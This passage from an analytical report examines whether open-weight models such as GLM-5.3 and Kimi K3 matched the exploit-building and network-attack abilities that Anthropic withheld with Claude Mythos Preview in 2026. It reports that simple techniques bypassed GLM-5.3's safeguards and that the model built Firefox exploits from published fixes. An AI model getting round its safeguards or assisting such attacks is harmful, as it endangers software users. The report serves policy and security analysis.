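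The further claim, that demand then shortens the lag, is weaker. People who download weights pay the developer nothing, and paying customers of the hosted service use up scarce chips. eWeek reports that after the GLM-5.3 launch, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea said Z.ai "remains on a completely unsustainable commercial footing" and that more agent use would increase its losses. DeepSeek had more demand for V4-Pro than it could serve. New customers might help such companies raise money from investors, but they don't directly supply the compute for a better model.

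Urgency may matter more than revenue. The Chinese security firm 360 claimed in June that its vulnerability-finding system had reached the level of Mythos, and Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, according to CNA. Nobody has independently verified 360's claim. An older case suggests that such effects are hard to isolate. The US limited chip exports to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies soon turned heavily to open weights. But *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, points out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT the next month. Chinese developers therefore had two reasons to hurry, and the timing alone doesn't show which one mattered.

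### The decision to publish

The lag is the time an open-weight developer takes to reach a capability plus the time it then waits before publishing the weights. A few companies choose how long to wait.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but chose to delay releasing the weights for a safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open-weight models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. noze gives 25 August as the release date, but that appears to be when Z.ai created the online folder for the files.

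Z.ai promised to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work, train it to refuse malicious tasks, and limit the most sensitive functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Only the trained refusals go with a downloaded copy. Z.ai's model card for the published weights still lists the exploit scores from the launch, and Anthropic and Epoch AI both got working exploits out of GLM-5.3 afterwards. The delay therefore seems to have made the hosted model safer without removing the restricted capability from the weights.

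The licence also changed. GLM-5.2 had the very permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3's is almost the same, but a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before it offers the model to others as a service. This could affect a large cloud provider, but an extortion gang is unlikely to have that much revenue or to comply with the licence.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that Chinese risk management for open weights is becoming "more sophisticated". The delay's measured effect on the lag was 14 days, though the precedent may matter later.

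Other companies have held models back for longer, and not necessarily for safety. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI "the Path Forward", but by spring 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu became more open, releasing its ERNIE 4.5 model openly after the success of DeepSeek R1. Company strategy, government policy and the need for revenue can all change whether a company opens its models, even when nobody's technical knowledge has changed.

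One company's decision to publish a model can move the open-weight frontier a long way. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 raised the best open-weight result on ExploitBench from Kimi K3's 32 percent to 54 percent. If Z.ai had kept the model closed, the gap to Mythos 5 would have stayed at 46 points instead of shrinking to 24, though another company might have published something similar a few months later. The lag would grow by a month every month if the handful of leading open-weight developers all stopped publishing, and it would end the day a closed developer published its best model.

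## Have open-weight models supplied what was withheld in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available test of the displacement argument. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to "a limited group of critical industry partners" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Mozilla*, 2026), and outsiders have since tried several open-weight models on the same kinds of work. Within five months, anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well. Open-weight models that were good at finding flaws arrived sooner, but the evidence that open-weight models can carry out long attacks alone is still weak.

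### What Anthropic withheld, and how big a jump it was

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, and limited the release to give trusted defenders a head start. Those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla alone found 271 in Firefox 150 before releasing it in April, according to Ars Technica.

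Anthropic therefore expected open-weight models to catch up eventually. Judging the restriction requires knowing when they did and which of Mythos Preview's abilities they matched.

In June, Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on whether the jump was real, and considered building exploits separately from finding flaws. It used its Cyber ECI to assess exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the UK institute's cyber ranges and a test on Ethereum contracts.

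Models' ability to find flaws was harder to judge because every public benchmark for it was too easy for the best models. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded each month. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. The rise could reflect a much better model, but these organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and "dramatically improved" techniques for steering them and filtering their output. An older model with the same budget and software might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging more accurately which flaws were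 serious.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model also continued to progress on hacking puzzles and improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. Anthropic was therefore restricting at least three abilities, and an open-weight model could match one of them months before it matches another.

### A closed rival within weeks

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model passed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Opus 4.7. It was also the second model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

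Some people took results like these to mean that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to the fact that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger one in April. Several tests were also so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference. On newer, harder tests, the April version was clearly better at building exploits.

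GPT-5.5 was therefore only a partial substitute, and its weights were closed. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their best models for building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GPT-5.5 made Anthropic's restriction look less effective on its own, but an attacker turned away by both companies still needed an open-weight model.

### The open-weight substitutes

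| Date in 2026 | Days since Mythos Preview | What became available | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview, to selected organisations | |
| April | At most 23 | GPT-5.5, a closed model | Close on short tasks, weaker at exploits |
| 16 June | 70 | GLM-5.2's weights | Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's |
| 27 July | 111 | Kimi K3's weights | Better than GLM-5.2, but no complete exploits |
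| 28 August | 143 | GLM-5.3's weights | Complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot's deadline for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Stronger than Kimi K3 in Moonshot's own test |

Hackers took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that attackers switch to open-weight models, but it doesn't show that a closed model had refused them first or that any of their attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute for Mythos Preview in building exploits. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 produced no complete exploits in the joint UK and US test of Kimi K3.

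### Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI published that test on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service. They tested the model on ExploitBench and on UK AISI's 32-step company network, with initial access already granted.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
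| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

Full code execution, the most severe outcome ExploitBench measures, lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3's score of 32.2 percent comes entirely from credit for earlier stages.

The leading American models are a harder standard than Mythos Preview. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57 percent on ExploitBench earlier that month, so Kimi K3 was about 25 points behind the withheld model, compared with 44 behind the leading American models. But it wasn't an adequate substitute. In Anthropic's later test, Mythos Preview completed 56 exploits in 410 attempts, or about 14 percent. At that rate, Kimi K3 would have had less than a 1 percent chance of completing none in its 41 attempts. The two tests used different setups, so the exact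 probability isn't reliable, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, where it completed the attack in one of ten runs. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, but ten runs are too few to tell the models apart. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody had given it access. The simulated network lacked a real company's defenders and alarms.

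If attempts were independent, about 12 runs of Kimi K3 would be as likely to produce at least one success as a single run of a model that succeeds seven times in ten. At the $46 AISI estimated for a run with GLM-5.2, 12 runs would cost around $550, though Kimi K3's price may be quite different. The cost of repeated runs would therefore not protect a badly defended company.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the test. Forkast reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that their custom licence lets others run the model on their own infrastructure. From that date, an attacker could download a model that sometimes completed a simple network attack but had not completed any exploit on ExploitBench.

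### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

GLM-5.3 changed that a month later. In Anthropic's September test, it completed 50 exploits in 410 attempts, only six fewer than Mythos Preview. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts probably mean ten per flaw. Despite the similar totals, one model may have succeeded repeatedly on a few flaws while the other succeeded occasionally on many, which would matter to an attacker who needs an exploit for one particular flaw.

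In an assessment of 17 September cited by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. It lagged leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.

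GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in exploits sooner than the old trend implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend, closed models would otherwise have reached its level in about November 2026. Open-weight models, lagging by four to seven months, would then have followed between March and June 2027. Even at the low end of Epoch's interval, with a lead of three months and a lag of four, open-weight models would not have caught up until November 2026, but GLM-5.3's weights came out in August.

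GLM-5.3 may have made a jump of its own, which would fit the large gains Z.ai reported from extra training on the same base model. Or it may match Mythos Preview on exploits but not on all the other skills in the index. Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the Cyber ECI gives some support to the second explanation, though both could be true. Either way, anyone who concluded in April from Mythos Preview's jump that its head start would last a year would have been wrong about the ability that most worried Anthropic.

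GLM-5.3 also produced exploits outside the benchmarks. Kumari reports that in one session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and built an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. This took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40. The researchers were experienced, so the 20 minutes is weak evidence of how long a novice would need.

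GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and chose the attacks itself, but GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular set, the company reported, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

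The results on long attacks are less favourable to GLM-5.3, which completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the tests were not identical, and Astra is much newer than Mythos Preview, the relevant comparison for the April restriction. Epoch AI's list of benchmark scores shows that Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of its runs on Irregular's scenarios and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 percent. GLM-5.3 failed ten of its 13 scenarios every time, so it completed at most 23 percent of its runs, assuming equal numbers of runs per scenario, and probably fewer. If the sets of scenarios were about equally hard, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview in autumn 2026.

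Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, another of the UK institute's simulated networks, in three of ten attempts, after every other model the institute had tested on it had failed. An open-weight model that could do the same would be much stronger evidence of a match than Kimi K3's one success on the easier network.

### Moonshot holds back

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed data about hacking from the training text and practice environments of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might otherwise have been expected to close the remaining gap. The company said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of AI hacking ability any further.

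On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, at 19 percent rather than 9.5. If Moonshot's figures are right, the measures did reduce the model's ability, but nobody outside the company had verified the figures when it announced the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than Kimi K3.

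Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and Raschka's comparison of 3 December counted the model as open-weight. Moonshot's figures don show how the model compares with Mythos Preview in hacking, because they come from a test that only Moonshot runs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) suggested from early benchmark data that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. If so, Moonshot's measures slowed open-weight progress in hacking without stopping it. GLM-5.3 remains the open-weight model with the best independent evidence that it can do what Anthropic withheld.

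The Indian Express reports that China has proposed its own export controls, which would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft is open for comment, and the article doesn't say whether the rules would cover the weights of a general-purpose model. The rules could limit future models, but people have already downloaded GLM-5.3.

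### Good enough is enough

So far the comparison has been with Mythos Preview's scores, but an attacker may be able to break into a system with a model well below Mythos Preview.

This objection is most persuasive for finding flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. If so, withholding Mythos Preview did little to keep such flaws hidden. Attackers and defenders could also run many copies of a cheap model at once and search much more code than a single expensive model could.

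But recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it in a whole browser, where it could be anywhere among millions of lines. A model may also flag sound code. One that called every passage dangerous would recognise every one of Anthropic's flaws but would be useless. AISLE's claim would therefore be stronger if the same models searched whole programs and did not flag the repaired versions. Even then, the claim would cover only finding flaws, because a model can identify unsafe code without being able to exploit it.

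Mythos Preview's own results sometimes support the objection better. Maintainers of curl, a widely used code library that experts and AI tools had already checked many times, found that Mythos Preview had identified one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. On code like this, a refused user lost very little. But curl is unusual because earlier checks had left few flaws for any model to find. A better model may find much more in software that has been checked less carefully.

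Mozilla's experience supports the same conclusion. It had found many unknown flaws in Firefox with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold to the public. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in the British and American tests of cyber ability, so it probably could have found some of those flaws too. It would still have needed the kind of software that Mozilla's engineers built around their models. A well-funded attacker could probably build something similar, but a novice might have to wait for someone to publish it.

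Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms also matters less to attackers than to defenders. A company that receives 1,000 warnings has to check them all, because any could be real, while an attacker can stop at the first one that leads to a working attack.

### The Firefox test

The best evidence that an open-weight model is good enough for a serious attack comes from Epoch AI's work on Firefox in autumn 2026. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, so attackers have a short time to work out the flaw and exploit it. Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could do both using only the information available when each version came out.

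It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Just opening a malicious page would have given the attacker access to files on the user's computer, including saved passwords. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's own, blocked the work.

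The $1,000 per successful attack excludes most of what Epoch spent. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early tests and a realistic environment in which the model could work offline. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. The first attacker would have to pay for at least some of the preparation, but each further attack would then be cheap. Ament and colleagues designed the test to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but such an attacker may not have the skill to prepare it or $100,000 to spend.

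A similar attempt on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about another $100,000. Chrome may have been harder to attack, and Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Firefox may also have become harder to attack since. The attacks on its most recent versions depended on an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

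Mythos Preview had done comparable work earlier. Anthropic reports that the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards off. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show that it is the better model, because the two tests measured success differently. Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch counted whole releases, which can contain many fixes, and a model needed only one usable fix per release. Anthropic also required the exploit to run code, while Epoch required it only to read a file.

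But an attacker who wants to steal Firefox users' passwords may only need to read files. GLM-5.3 was good enough for that, whether or not Mythos Preview would have been faster or succeeded more often. The result also complicates the argument for giving defenders a head start. Project Glasswing helped defenders find thousands of flaws, but each published fix can show attackers where to look, so defenders only benefit if the fix reaches users first. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days, while Firefox and Chrome now update weekly.

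None of this shows how many attackers have used open-weight models in this way. Axios reported in August that researchers at Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agent is software that lets a model act, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't show that the attackers used open weights or that a closed developer had refused them.

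### Which parts of the restriction lasted

If every attacker Anthropic refused was willing to switch to another model, as critics of restrictions assume, then displacement would have cancelled the effect of different parts of the restriction at different times.

| Restricted capability | Best-supported substitute | Would displacement have cancelled the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | GLM-5.2 | Probably for the most part, by 16 June |
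| Building exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.3 | Yes, on the benchmark evidence, from 28 August |
| Exploiting fixes before users receive them | GLM-5.3 | For Firefox, by mid-September; not shown for Chrome |
| Carrying out a long attack alone | Kimi K3, then GLM-5.3 | Partly, from 27 July, and only on weakly defended networks |

The June date for finding flaws is the least certain. It depends on GLM-5.2's similarity to Opus 4.6 and on doubt about how much better Mythos Preview was at this work. If AISLE's small models can search whole programs, much of the restriction on finding flaws never had an effect. If most of the rise in recorded vulnerabilities came from Mythos Preview's ability and not from extra spending, the date should be later. Running GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget would resolve most of this uncertainty.

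The date is much firmer for exploits. Kimi K3 completed none in July, while GLM-5.3, whose weights could be downloaded from 28 August, completed 50 to Mythos Preview's 56. The restriction on this ability therefore held for 143 days. In the toy model, the ratio of 50 to 56 gives a crude estimate for *q* of about 0.89, just above the break-even point of 0.875. The break-even point depends on invented numbers and a ratio of test results is not really *q*, but Kimi K3's result would have put *q* near the bottom of the same scale a month earlier.

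Restrictions have remained effective longest against long attacks. In late July, a patient attacker with access to a badly defended network could get some use from Kimi K3, though many runs would fail. An attacker who needed to succeed on the first attempt could not rely on it, and GLM-5.3's results on Irregular's scenarios suggest that GLM-5.3 didn't fully replace Mythos Preview either. Up to December 2026, withholding Mythos Preview may therefore still have denied some attackers a model that could manage a whole intrusion, although they could already download one that would write the exploits for it.
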